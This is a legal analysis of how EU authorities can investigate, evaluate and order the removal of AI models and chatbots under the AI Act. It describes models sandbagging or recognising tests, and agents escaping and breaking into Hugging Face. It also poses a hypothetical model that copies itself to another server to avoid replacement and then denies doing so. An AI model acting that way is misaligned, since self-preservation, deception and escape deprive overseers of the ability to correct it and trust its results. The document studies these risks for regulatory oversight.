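After an incident with a high-risk system, the provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures under the rules on serious risk. These requirements will have little effect until December 2027.

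Incident reports have two gaps. A serious incident involves actual harm, so a provider need not report a model's failed attempt to disable its monitoring. Reports may also go to another regulator. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, the AI Act would require reports only of violations of fundamental rights. The AI authority might then learn of a power cut from the cybersecurity regulator rather than from the provider.

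Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. Under the Code's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, questions whether this principle will hold in practice. It would not stop the Commission from investigating the facts in the report.

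**Information requests.** *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that model providers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. A provider that gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. Signatories of the Code of Practice must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so the Commission could ask, long after a model's release, what the lab knew about it.

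National authorities have similar powers over the systems they supervise. If the documents are in another member state, a national authority can ask its counterpart there to obtain them, and the counterpart normally has 30 days to do so.

**Alerts from the scientific panel.** Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, or to one that appears to belong in the systemic-risk class. An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of members must also vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 experts, so an alert needs 31 votes. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider first. The Commission may investigate after an alert but does not have to.

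**Complaints.** Anyone who believes an AI system breaks the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the AI Office can act on complaints about the systems it supervises. Only companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain about it. Fear of retaliation may stop these companies from complaining here too, so Uuk asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default.

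**Whistleblowers.** Employees may know about test results that a lab has not disclosed. The EU's whistleblower directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches, and Article 87 extends it to breaches of the AI Act. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter still saw gaps and asked for a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous communication. The AI Office opened one that November. An engineer in California would probably still depend mainly on American law for protection against dismissal.

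### When the Commission can test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations, after consulting the AI Board. The Office can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level from models classified as having systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

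Before it asks for access, the AI Office may talk to the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards. The request must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and mention the fines for refusal.

The Proceedings Regulation spells out how deep the access can go. According to the European Commission, its evaluators may ask for:

- **a programming interface**, through which they can send the model questions, as a customer would
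- **source code**, which could show how the lab's software runs the model and filters its answers
- **the weights**, which would let them study the model from the inside or retrain a copy to see what it can do without its safeguards
- **the hosting infrastructure**, the computers and software on which the model runs
- **the system state**, which they could inspect and change while the model is working.

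They can also ask for every level of access that the lab's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission probably could not demand the weights just to check for a missing copyright policy. The provider may not impose limits that materially impede the tests, such as a connection too slow to run them. The Commission can set minimum speeds in its decision.

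The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging that could record the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the provider could see which tests the Commission runs and train the model to pass them.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can hire independent experts through an open call or a public procurement procedure. It can build a standing list from such a call, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

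When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources with AI providers, and contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential information. The provider can object, but its objections can end an appointment only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria.

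The rules on independence changed after a consultation on the draft in early 2026. Uuk had criticised the lack of a duty to declare interests and proposed that the Commission dismiss experts whose independence was compromised. The final regulation contains both a duty to declare and grounds for dismissal, but not his stricter proposals, such as a 12-month ban on working for a model provider after an evaluation.

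CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to appointing evaluators from the scientific panel in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It argued that a body responsible for raising alerts might not be impartial when it tests the model. This concern is reasonable for an expert who voted for the alert in question, but it is a weak reason to exclude all 60 members, since qualified evaluators are scarce and the Commission could choose a member who had not taken part in the alert.

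### The dispute over access

CCIA Europe called evaluators' access under the draft "unlimited" and disproportionate. It wanted them to use a programming interface first and ask for more access only as a last resort, because weights and source code are among a lab's most valuable secrets. The Future of Life Institute supported deep access because tests through an interface alone can miss serious risks.

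The Act supports CCIA Europe's position only in part. The Commission must try information requests first for a compliance check, but Article 92 sets no such condition for an investigation of systemic risk. CCIA Europe also quotes the Act's reference to "further appropriate technical means and tools" but leaves out the next three words, "including source code", so legislators expected the Commission to look beyond the interface in some cases.

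The Act does not mention weights or infrastructure, so a lab could argue that the Proceedings Regulation goes further than the Act allows. The argument would probably fail, because the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad. A lab would have a better chance of defeating a particular request by showing that the evaluators could have answered the same question with less access.

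CCIA Europe has a stronger point on logging. Labs must protect their most capable models against theft, and a lab that turns off its logs may not notice an intruder. The association suggested a controlled test environment where logging stays on. The Commission could accept something similar if the lab could not read the logs during the evaluation. The Commission would need to keep careful records of its own in any case, or the lab could later argue that nobody can check what the evaluators did.

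### Why good and bad results are both open to doubt

A model may do well in a test because it recognises the test. It may also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Uuk cites an April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR warned that its tests could not reliably rule out sandbagging and that it had only limited information about the model.

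Models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo had seen no extreme misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that it could not learn much without many more experiments.

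In court, a lab would also raise other objections to a bad result. Test designers often invent dramatic situations, such as an office in which the model discovers that it is about to be replaced. A model that recognises the scene as invented may misbehave because the story seems to call for it. The model may also have misunderstood an unclear instruction, or misbehaved in only a few of several thousand attempts. But behaviour in a test can also have real victims, as when OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face.

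Access to a model's weights could help settle such disputes. Researchers can sometimes find the internal activity that accompanies the model's recognition of a test, and suppress it. If a well-behaved model then starts to misbehave, its earlier good result was misleading. If a badly behaved model continues to misbehave, the lab can no longer easily argue that it did so only because it recognised the test. The method is imperfect because suppressing one part of a model's activity can disturb others.

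Evaluators can also test the model on copies of real work instead of invented dramatic scenarios, and compare the results with records of how it behaves for customers. Uuk asks for longer evaluations and for access to versions of the model without safeguards, which show what it could do if the safeguards failed. The final regulation does not mention these versions, but the Commission could probably get them if the lab's own staff use them.

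### What the precautionary principle allows

Under the precautionary principle, EU authorities may act against a serious risk while its existence or extent is still uncertain. The EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but the courts also apply it to public health. Its use for AI would be new, but the Code's signatories accept that the principle is important for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

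In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The member states' governments feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people, although the EU's scientific advisers had found no immediate danger. The court held that the governments did not have to wait for proof, or for people to fall ill. They could also depart from the advice if they gave scientific reasons. But they needed as thorough a risk assessment as the circumstances allowed, and could not rely on "mere conjecture".

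The *Bayer* case concerned pesticides that the Commission had restricted in 2013 to protect bees. The lower court ruled in 2018 that the Commission needed solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about the pesticides' safety, but did not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. The Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal in 2021. The case helps the Commission less with general-purpose models, because a company may sell a pesticide only after showing that it is safe enough for approval. A general-purpose model needs no approval, so the Commission cannot expect a lab to dispel every reasonable doubt.

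On the same day in 2018, in a case brought by BASF, the lower court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on another pesticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it or of taking no action. An authority that acts as a precaution must therefore still consider the negative effects of its decision.

The precautionary principle could make it easier to prove a danger, but it cannot replace proof of a breach where the Act requires one. A national authority could not use it to order a withdrawal under Article 79 if the system breaks no rule. The principle fits the Commission's power to request mitigation much better, since a "serious and substantiated concern" is close to what *Pfizer* requires. Repeated test results from a particular model could be enough to support such a concern, but the theory that any sufficiently capable AI might one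 day turn against people would be conjecture.

### A popular model with worrying test results

Suppose a lab released a model with systemic risk in 2026, and thousands of companies now use it. In tests by the lab and by outside researchers, the model sometimes copies itself to another server when it learns that the lab plans to replace it, and then denies doing so. This suggests the model has aims its developers did not intend. Nobody has seen it do this in real use, and it has caused no serious harm.

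| Step | Could the authorities take it now? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Yes | The Commission needs the lab's test results to judge whether the lab is reducing systemic risk |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Probably | The panel would have to name a concrete risk, such as attacks on hospital networks |
| Evaluation | Yes | Article 92 requires no particular level of suspicion for a model in this class |
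| Mitigation request | Not yet | The Commission must evaluate the model itself first |
| Removal request | Probably not | The Commission could not yet explain why milder measures would fail |
| Interim measure | Probably not | The tests alone show neither a breach by the lab nor an urgent danger |
| Order against the lab's own chatbot | No | The chatbot breaks neither the prohibitions nor the transparency rules |

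An evaluation could provide the evidence needed to order mitigation. The Commission would need to show that the behaviour also occurs in realistic settings and does not depend on the model recognising a test. It would also need to show that the behaviour creates systemic risk. A model that tries to copy itself but lacks the skill to succeed poses little such risk. If the model could also break into well-defended networks, and companies were giving it access to important servers, the concern would be serious and substantiated.

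Removal would remain harder to justify. The Commission would not have to show that the model had already harmed someone, but it would have to weigh a danger that might never materialise against the disruption that removal would cause for thousands of companies. It could more easily defend a restriction that barred the model from working unsupervised on important servers. The case for full removal would be much stronger if the model had evaded such limits, or if the lab could not enforce them.

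The lab's reaction may be easier to prove than the model's aims. Article 55 requires the lab to assess and reduce "possible" systemic risks, so the duty applies even when a risk is uncertain. If internal emails showed that the lab had seen the results and decided not to investigate them, the Commission would have good evidence of a breach and could fine the lab for it. If there were also evidence of urgent danger, the Commission might have enough for an interim measure.

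## How fast could an order take effect?

In a clear emergency, an authority could probably get a chatbot or its model off the European market within a week, if the company obeyed. A disputed case would more likely take between three weeks and two years, depending on the procedure. Most of this difference comes from the slowest steps, evaluating the product and talking to the company, which have no legal deadline.

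### A timetable for one harmful chatbot

Suppose a chatbot emotionally pressures seriously ill people to stop taking their medicine, several users end up in hospital, and this breaks the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. The behaviour comes from the underlying model, which has systemic risk, and the lab that developed it has known about the problem for weeks. If the lab also made the chatbot, the AI Office is responsible for both. If another company built the chatbot, a national authority is responsible for the chatbot and the Commission for the model.

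The table shows the number of calendar days from the first credible reports until people in the EU can no longer reach the chatbot or model on the company's servers. It converts 10 working days to 14 calendar days, and 15 working days to 21 calendar days.

| Procedure | Fixed legal limits | Steps with no limit | Shortest total | Realistic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National authority bans the chatbot (Article 79) | At least 14 days for comments, at most 21 to correct the fault, at least 14 for comments on the ban | Evaluation | 5 days | 140 to 230 days |
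| AI Office orders a corrective measure against the chatbot | At least 14 days for comments | Investigation, time to comply | 5 days | 60 to 180 days |
| AI Office adopts a non-compliance decision on the chatbot (Article 75c) | At least 14 days for comments | Investigation, dialogue, access to the file, time to comply | 40 days | 1 to 2 years |
| Commission requests removal of the model (Article 93) | At least 14 days for comments | Evaluation, dialogue, time to comply | 5 days | 120 to 270 days |
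| Commission orders an interim measure against the model | At least 14 days for comments | Gathering first evidence, time to comply | 3 days | 20 to 60 days |

The totals are estimates. The shortest assume that the authority has convincing evidence almost immediately and treats the case as urgent, and that the company complies the same day. The realistic ones assume that the company disputes the evidence and that the authority wants a well-documented case before it acts.

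The 14 days for comments come from Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Article 94 of the AI Act extends the right to comment to model providers (Springlex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, 2024), and the Digital Omnibus extends it to companies that the AI Office supervises. The shortest totals are possible because the authority may act first and hear the company afterwards if the case is too urgent to wait.

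A national authority that used every fixed period in full would need 49 days on top of its evaluation. It could save two weeks by asking for comments on the correction and the ban at the same time, and could save more by giving the company only a day or two to fix the chatbot. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked within about a day in 2023, though under a different law.

The AI Office's quickest tool is the corrective measure. The measures it can order, which come from the Market Surveillance Regulation, include withdrawing or recalling a product "immediately" (EUR-Lex). But the Office would first have to find a breach, and the model's provider would argue that the Office must send preliminary findings before ordering a recall. A cautious Office might therefore choose the much slower non-compliance decision.

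The estimate of one to two years for that decision is based on a similar procedure under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened a case against the social network X on 18 December 2023 and adopted its first non-compliance decision on 5 December 2025, almost two years later. A case about people in hospital would have a higher priority, but the Office would still have to investigate, write its findings, give the lab access to the evidence and consider the lab's reply.

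### Why evaluation and talks decide the speed

Shortening the fixed periods would not speed up most cases much. Halving all of them in the national procedure would end a case about 25 days sooner, while halving an evaluation of three to six months would save 45 to 90 days. For a request to remove a model, the only fixed period is the 14 days for comments, which is at most 12 percent of the realistic total.

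Article 92 sets no limit on how long an evaluation of a model may take. Consulting the AI Board and talking to the lab beforehand also take time. The European Commission then sets a deadline for access to the model. The lab can ask for more time, and the Commission's Proceedings Regulation requires it to consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

Staffing is another constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Commission's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Two or three large evaluations at once could occupy much of the team, though the Commission can also hire outside experts.

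According to Uuk, organisations that test AI broadly agree that longer access produces more thorough evaluations. Uuk supports both longer evaluations and emergency orders, which are compatible because a temporary order could protect the public while the tests continue.

Talks with the company are optional, but they can easily delay an order. The company might offer a new filter, wait for the AI Office to test it, and then offer a better one. The delay is worthwhile if the filters work, because thousands of products can keep using the model. Otherwise, the Office has to decide when to end the talks, with no deadline for doing so.

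Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described the powers in roughly this order on 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he mentioned evaluating models and demanding that providers reduce risks, and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. If the Commission followed this order in the example, it would spend months on the model before asking for its removal.

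Another delay can occur before the AI Office begins. If a national authority notices the harm from the lab's own chatbot first, it has to refer the case to the Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Office is free to answer the same day, and in this example it would probably answer quickly.

Once the order arrives, the technical work is fast if the company controls the servers. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours of the American order in June 2026.

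If a lab refuses to comply, the Commission can only fine it, and must first send preliminary findings and give the lab at least 21 days to reply. The March 2026 draft had set a minimum of 14 days, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases. Writing the findings and the final decision would take longer than any of these reply periods, and the model could stay on the market in the meantime.

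### An emergency order against a model

Article 5(3) of the Proceedings Regulation is meant to avoid that wait. It has been in force since 10 August 2026 and allows the Commission to order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose model. There are three conditions:

- **Urgency:** the Commission cannot safely wait for the ordinary procedure.
- **A risk of serious damage:** the danger must concern health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, such as fundamental rights. The damage need not have happened yet.
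- **A prima facie breach:** the evidence must show, at first sight, that the provider has broken the AI Act.

The medicine example probably meets all three. People are already in hospital, and the lab has known about the problem for weeks. If the lab did nothing in that time, it probably broke its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

If a provider had been testing its model carefully and had only just discovered a problem, the Commission would struggle to show a breach, however dangerous the model was. It would have to rely on Article 93, which does not expressly require a breach. Interim measures are also of little use against models placed on the market before August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models.

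Article 5(3) lists "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market" as one measure, and the word "including" before it shows that others are possible. For example, the Commission could order the lab to block conversations about medicine or to stop accepting new customers. If such an order ended the danger, it would be easier to defend than a full shutdown.

Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that the power also covers models already on the market, but the final text does not say so explicitly. The power probably covers them anyway, because "making available" is not limited to the first supply of a model. It is less certain to cover disabling existing customers' accounts, for the same reason that a withdrawal may not reach those customers. The Commission should therefore state in its order whose access must end.

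The Commission can use the power only "before opening proceedings" that can lead to a fine. Uuk called this limit "arbitrary" because a serious danger may become apparent during a long investigation. An order already in force would presumably continue after proceedings opened, since the limit concerns when the Commission may issue it. But if the lab's model began to cause a new kind of harm a month into the proceedings, the Commission might not be able to issue a second order.

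The Commission could argue that the new harm involved a different breach, for which it had not yet opened proceedings. It could also send a request under Article 93, which has no such time limit. In practice, the rule, though meant for urgent danger, gives the Commission a reason to delay opening a fining case for as long as it might need an emergency order.

### Can the Commission give itself this power?

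Interim measures against models do not appear in the AI Act, only in the Proceedings Regulation, an implementing act that the Commission adopted itself. Member states' representatives backed it in committee, but neither they nor the Commission can add powers that the Act does not give.

CCIA Europe argued in April 2026 that Article 5(3) does this and should be deleted. It said the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation grant such powers only over AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, for which Uuk wrote, called the power "indispensable" to credible product safety law because failures in a model can spread quickly to many products and users.

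CCIA Europe's claim is correct if it refers only to emergency orders, but too broad if it refers to removal in general, because Article 93 lets the Commission request the removal of a model. The Institute's argument explains why the power to issue emergency orders would be useful, but does not show that the Commission legally has it.

Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows legislators to give the Commission implementing powers where a law needs uniform conditions to work across the EU. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about EURES, the European network of employment services, the Court of Justice said that an implementing act may add detail that is necessary or appropriate for carrying out the law, if it respects the law's general aims. It may not amend or supplement the law, even on minor points. The Commission won because its rules only added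 detail.

The Proceedings Regulation cites two provisions of the AI Act as its legal basis. Neither fits an emergency order well:

| Provision | What it lets the Commission regulate | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Article 92(6) | Arrangements and conditions for evaluating models | An order to stop supplying a model is not part of an evaluation |
| Article 101(6) | Arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine | The Commission must issue the order before those proceedings open, and the order burdens the provider instead of protecting it |

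The six recitals in the regulation's preamble do not discuss interim measures either. They cover evaluations, hearings, access to documents and time limits. One recital says the Commission may "request measures" before it opens a fining case, which seems to refer to Article 93.

Another judgment favours CCIA Europe. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders that the Council had adopted under implementing powers. The rules let border guards stop and search ships and detain people, and the Court held that such intrusive powers required a decision by legislators. Taking a product off the market is less intrusive than detaining someone, but it can still destroy a business and could affect thousands of other companies.

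The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). A British camera shop wanted the Commission to make the manufacturer Hasselblad resume supplies while the Commission investigated a competition complaint. The competition regulation then in force did not mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission could order them because they were "indispensable for the effective exercise of its functions", since a company could otherwise do lasting damage before the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's word is close to this legal test.

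The Commission could argue that the AI Act contains a similar implied power, because a request to remove a model would achieve little if the harm had spread before the evaluation ended. Article 94 also supports this argument. It gives model providers the hearing rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, including the exception for urgent measures. Legislators would probably not have included that exception if the Commission could never act urgently against a model.

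However, the power in *Camera Care* came from a law that let the Commission order companies to end an infringement. Proceedings under Article 101 of the AI Act can lead only to a fine. In *Ford v Commission* (1984), the Court annulled an interim order that went beyond what the final decision could have required. A lab would argue that the Commission cannot remove its model as an interim measure when the final decision could not remove it.

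The Commission would have to rely on Article 93 to answer *Ford*. It could treat the emergency order as a provisional removal request. Article 5(3) would then add no new power and would only set out when the Commission will use an existing one urgently. But Article 93 contains no authority to adopt implementing rules, and it refers to a "request", while Article 5(3) refers to an "order".

Legislators have also written interim measures into several laws since *Camera Care*, including the Digital Services Act in 2022, so the lack of such measures in the AI Act looks deliberate. The Omnibus, which legislators adopted in July 2026, strengthens this impression. It let the AI Office carry out inspections and impose daily penalties for systems but did not mention interim measures against models, even though the Commission had published its draft of Article 5(3) four months earlier.

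A court would therefore probably reject Article 5(3) as an independent source of power. An individual order could have a better chance if it also met Article 93's conditions and the Commission cited that article in its decision. The Commission would be wise to do this every time, at least until a court rules.

CCIA Europe's other objection, that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard, is weaker because Article 94 of the Act already gives them that right, so the regulation does not need to repeat it. The association also wanted the Commission to prove a "direct and immediate" risk. The final text does not require this, although a distant danger is unlikely to be urgent.

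### What if the lab ignores the order?

There is no clear penalty for ignoring an interim measure. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists the conduct for which it can fine a model provider:

- breaking the relevant provisions of the AI Act
- failing to answer an information request, or giving a wrong or misleading answer
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access for an evaluation.

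Interim measures are not on the list, and the Commission cannot extend it through an implementing act.

The Commission could try to use the first item. The AI Act requires model providers to cooperate with the Commission, and ignoring an emergency order could breach that duty. This argument works only if the order is lawful, because a provider need not cooperate with an order the Commission has no power to issue.

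The Commission could also fine the lab for the original breach, such as its failure to reduce systemic risk. It would have to prove that breach fully, since prima facie evidence is enough only for the interim measure. The lab's continued supply of the model after a formal warning would help to show intent and could increase the fine.

The safest option is to issue the interim measure together with an express Article 93 request that has the same content and deadline. A refusal would then fall under the third item on the list. But if the Commission can send that request within a day and fine the lab for refusing to comply, Article 5(3) adds little legal force.

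Its practical value is more that it would make it easier to act on incomplete evidence. The Commission could say openly that it was acting on a prima facie finding and would reconsider after an evaluation. A two-week suspension is easier to justify on that basis than a permanent withdrawal. But a request under Article 93 could also be temporary, so even this advantage may be small.

### Interim measures in other EU laws

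Other EU laws give the Commission a firmer basis for emergency orders:

| | General-purpose models | Digital Services Act | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | The Commission's own regulation | The law itself | The law itself, since 2004 |
| Danger required | Serious damage to health, safety or another public interest | Serious damage to users of the service | Serious and irreparable damage to competition |
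| Evidence of a breach | Prima facie | Prima facie | Prima facie |
| Timing | Only before fining proceedings open | During proceedings | Before the final decision |
| Duration | Not specified | A specified period, renewable | A specified period, renewable |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | None expressly provided | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover | 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Daily penalty | None expressly provided | Yes | Yes |

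The threshold for interim measures on models is lower than in competition law, because the damage does not have to be irreparable. The lack of an end date is unusual, and a court would probably expect the Commission to set one, since interim measures are meant to be temporary.

Even with a clear legal basis, an order can take months. On 26 June 2019, the Commission opened a competition case against the chipmaker Broadcom and announced that it wanted interim measures. It ordered them 112 days later, on 16 October, requiring Broadcom to stop applying certain contract terms that pushed customers to buy only from it. This was the Commission's first interim measures order in a competition case since 2001.

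An interim measure against a harmful model would probably be faster than one in a competition case, because harm to users' health is more urgent than harm to competition. But the Commission would be using an untested power on unfamiliar technical evidence, and its lawyers would want time to prepare for a legal challenge. The realistic estimate of 20 to 60 days accounts for both the urgency and these likely delays.

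The AI Office has no separate power to order interim measures for the chatbot. Articles 75a to 75d do not mention them, and Rijo does not list them among the subjects of the draft rules for AI Office proceedings. If the chatbot is part of a very large online platform that also appears to have broken the Digital Services Act, the Commission could use that Act instead. It would then have an express emergency power and a penalty for disobedience.

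### TikTok Lite

The Commission's quickest success of this kind under the Digital Services Act came in 2024, without a formal emergency order. That April, TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. The app's rewards programme gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends, which they could exchange for gift cards. The Commission feared that the programme was addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch.

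| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2024 | The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment |
| 22 April | After TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok had two days to respond |
| 24 April | TikTok suspended the programme in the EU voluntarily |
| 5 August | The Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU binding |

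The harmful feature was gone seven days after the Commission's first demand and two days after it threatened an order. The withdrawal became binding 105 days after the case opened. The Commission could act before finishing an evaluation because it could point to a missing document. An AI lab that could not produce its own safety assessment would be in a similar position, and the Commission could find out that the assessment was missing through an information request with a one-day deadline.

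Removing a model would be harder. TikTok gave up one new feature in two countries and kept its app, whereas a lab might lose all of the model's European customers, and those customers might lose the products they had built on it. That would give the lab more reason to resist and the Commission more reason to hesitate.

In the TikTok case, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened interim measures on the same day, which the Digital Services Act allows. It could not safely do the same with a general-purpose model, because it could lose the power to issue the order if it opened fining proceedings first. It would have to threaten the lab before opening a case, and the lab would face no express penalty for ignoring the threat unless the Commission also sent a request under Article 93.

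## How can a provider contest an order?

A provider can normally put its case to the authority before it issues an order, and challenge the order in court afterwards. The earlier step is often the better chance of keeping a product on sale, because suing in the EU's courts does not suspend an order and a judgment usually takes more than a year. The Commission must give a model provider more information and more time to reply before fining it than before asking it to withdraw its model, a difference that is hard to justify.

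### The hearing before an order

Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation sets the minimum rights of companies facing orders against either systems or models. Under the text adopted in 2019, an authority must state the "exact grounds" for an order, send it to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before deciding, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to comment.

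Suppose a national authority wants to ban a start-up's tutoring app because it reads pupils' emotions through their webcams, which Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits. The start-up could use the hearing to show that the authority tested an old version, or offer to remove the feature. Article 18 does not expressly require the authority to send its draft reasons in advance. But the start-up cannot answer an accusation it has not seen, so a court would probably expect the authority to send at least an outline of them.

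The notice of a ban must include the start-up's arguments, so they also reach the Commission and the other member states. Even if none of them objects, the start-up can still challenge the ban, because Article 79, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, preserves its rights under Article 18.

Article 94 of the AI Act gives the same rights to model providers. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describes these rights as a safeguard for cases where the Act's own procedures are not enough. Article 75d extends them to companies that the AI Office supervises. According to EUR-Lex, Article 75d covers all "operators", although the Omnibus's preamble mentions only providers in this context, so a deployer in the model provider's corporate group has these rights too.

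An authority can skip the hearing if urgency makes it impossible. It must then hear the company as soon as it can and review the order "promptly". The same authority carries out this review, and Article 18 sets no deadline for it.

Read literally, Article 18 gives a company either 10 working days to respond or no hearing. A shorter hearing would often be possible, though, and an authority that spent three weeks drafting an order would struggle to justify not giving the company two days to reply. But EU courts generally annul a decision over a missed hearing only if the company could have used the hearing to change the outcome. The start-up would have a good case, for example, if it could have shown that the authority tested the wrong app.

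### Does the Commission have to hear a lab before an emergency order?

The Proceedings Regulation's rule on interim measures against models does not mention a hearing. The rights in Article 18 almost certainly still apply, because the Commission cannot use its implementing regulation to remove a right that Article 94 grants.

Under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an EU institution must also hear a person before taking an individual measure that would harm them.

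The more realistic dispute is about when the hearing takes place. The Commission may order interim measures only when a risk of serious damage makes the case urgent. Article 18 excuses it from holding a prior hearing only if the urgency makes one impossible, though the Commission might claim that any urgent case allows it to act before the hearing. If a model were likely to help criminals attack hospitals within the next month, the case would be urgent, but the Commission would still have time to give the provider a few days to respond. If the attacks had already begun, it could probably act at once.

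### Extra safeguards before a fine

A model provider has additional rights when the Commission is preparing a fine. Article 101(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. Articles 7 to 9 of the Commission's Proceedings Regulation set out the details.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can request an extension before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

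The reply can be at most 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or about 35,000 words. Evidence in annexes does not count towards this limit if it is proportionate. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit in complex cases, but the final text contains no waiver. The limit seems unlikely to make a case unfair by itself, since a provider could put its test results in the annexes and use the 50 pages to explain them.

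Access to the Commission's file matters more. Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask for the file, which it receives in two forms:

- **For the provider itself:** the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out.
- **For its outside advisers:** normally the whole file without redactions. These are named lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has hired but does not employ, and they may not tell the provider what the documents contain.

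The advisers have one week to ask for a version of a document that can be shown to the provider. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the provider, or with another company in the same markets, within three years of the end of the investigation.

This system protects rival labs and start-ups that gave the Commission information, but it makes a technical defence harder. Suppose the Commission relies on a rival's report that a provider's model can break into hospital networks. The engineers who built the model could best explain why the rival's test was flawed, but they might see only a redacted copy of the report. An outside expert could read the full report but might not know the model well enough to spot the flaw.

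CCIA Europe asked for stronger rights of defence, but also for narrower access to unredacted documents and more time for companies to object to disclosure. These requests are in tension, and its members could be either the lab under investigation or the rival whose secrets are in the file.

Neither the provider nor its advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities, which could lead to a dispute about evaluations. For example, if a model attacked a network in 3 tests and refused in 200, the provider would want the records of all 203. The Commission must disclose the evaluation report if the findings mention it, but it might call the records of the other tests internal. A court would probably be sceptical. In *Solvay v Commission* (1995), a competition case, the EU's lower court held that the Commission could not decide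 alone which documents were useful to the defence.

### What a lab gets when the Commission only wants the model withdrawn

These extra safeguards apply only to proceedings that may lead to a fine. A lab that receives a removal request under Article 93 has the basic rights in Article 18 and any others it can derive from general EU law.

| Planned measure | What the company learns beforehand | Minimum time to reply | Access to the authority's file |
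|---|---|---|---|
| National order against a system | The grounds, at least in outline | 10 working days | Depends on national law |
| AI Office corrective measure against a system | The grounds, at least in outline | 10 working days | A general right, without detailed rules |
| AI Office non-compliance decision on a system | Preliminary findings, including the measures the Office is considering | 10 working days | Yes, on terms negotiated with the Office |
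| Commission request to remove a model | The grounds, at least in outline | 10 working days | No express right |
| Interim measure against a model | The grounds, unless the Commission acts first | 10 working days, unless the Commission acts first | No express right |
| Fine for a model provider | Preliminary findings | 21 days | Yes, partly through outside advisers |

The urgency exception can remove the 10 working days in the other cases too.

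The AI Office must send a lab preliminary findings and offer access to the Office's file before finding that the lab's chatbot breaks the Act, even if it does not plan a fine. The Commission need not do either before it asks for the removal of the model behind the chatbot, even though removal could disrupt thousands of other products. Legislators wrote the chatbot rules two years later and in more detail, which probably explains this odd difference better than any principle does.

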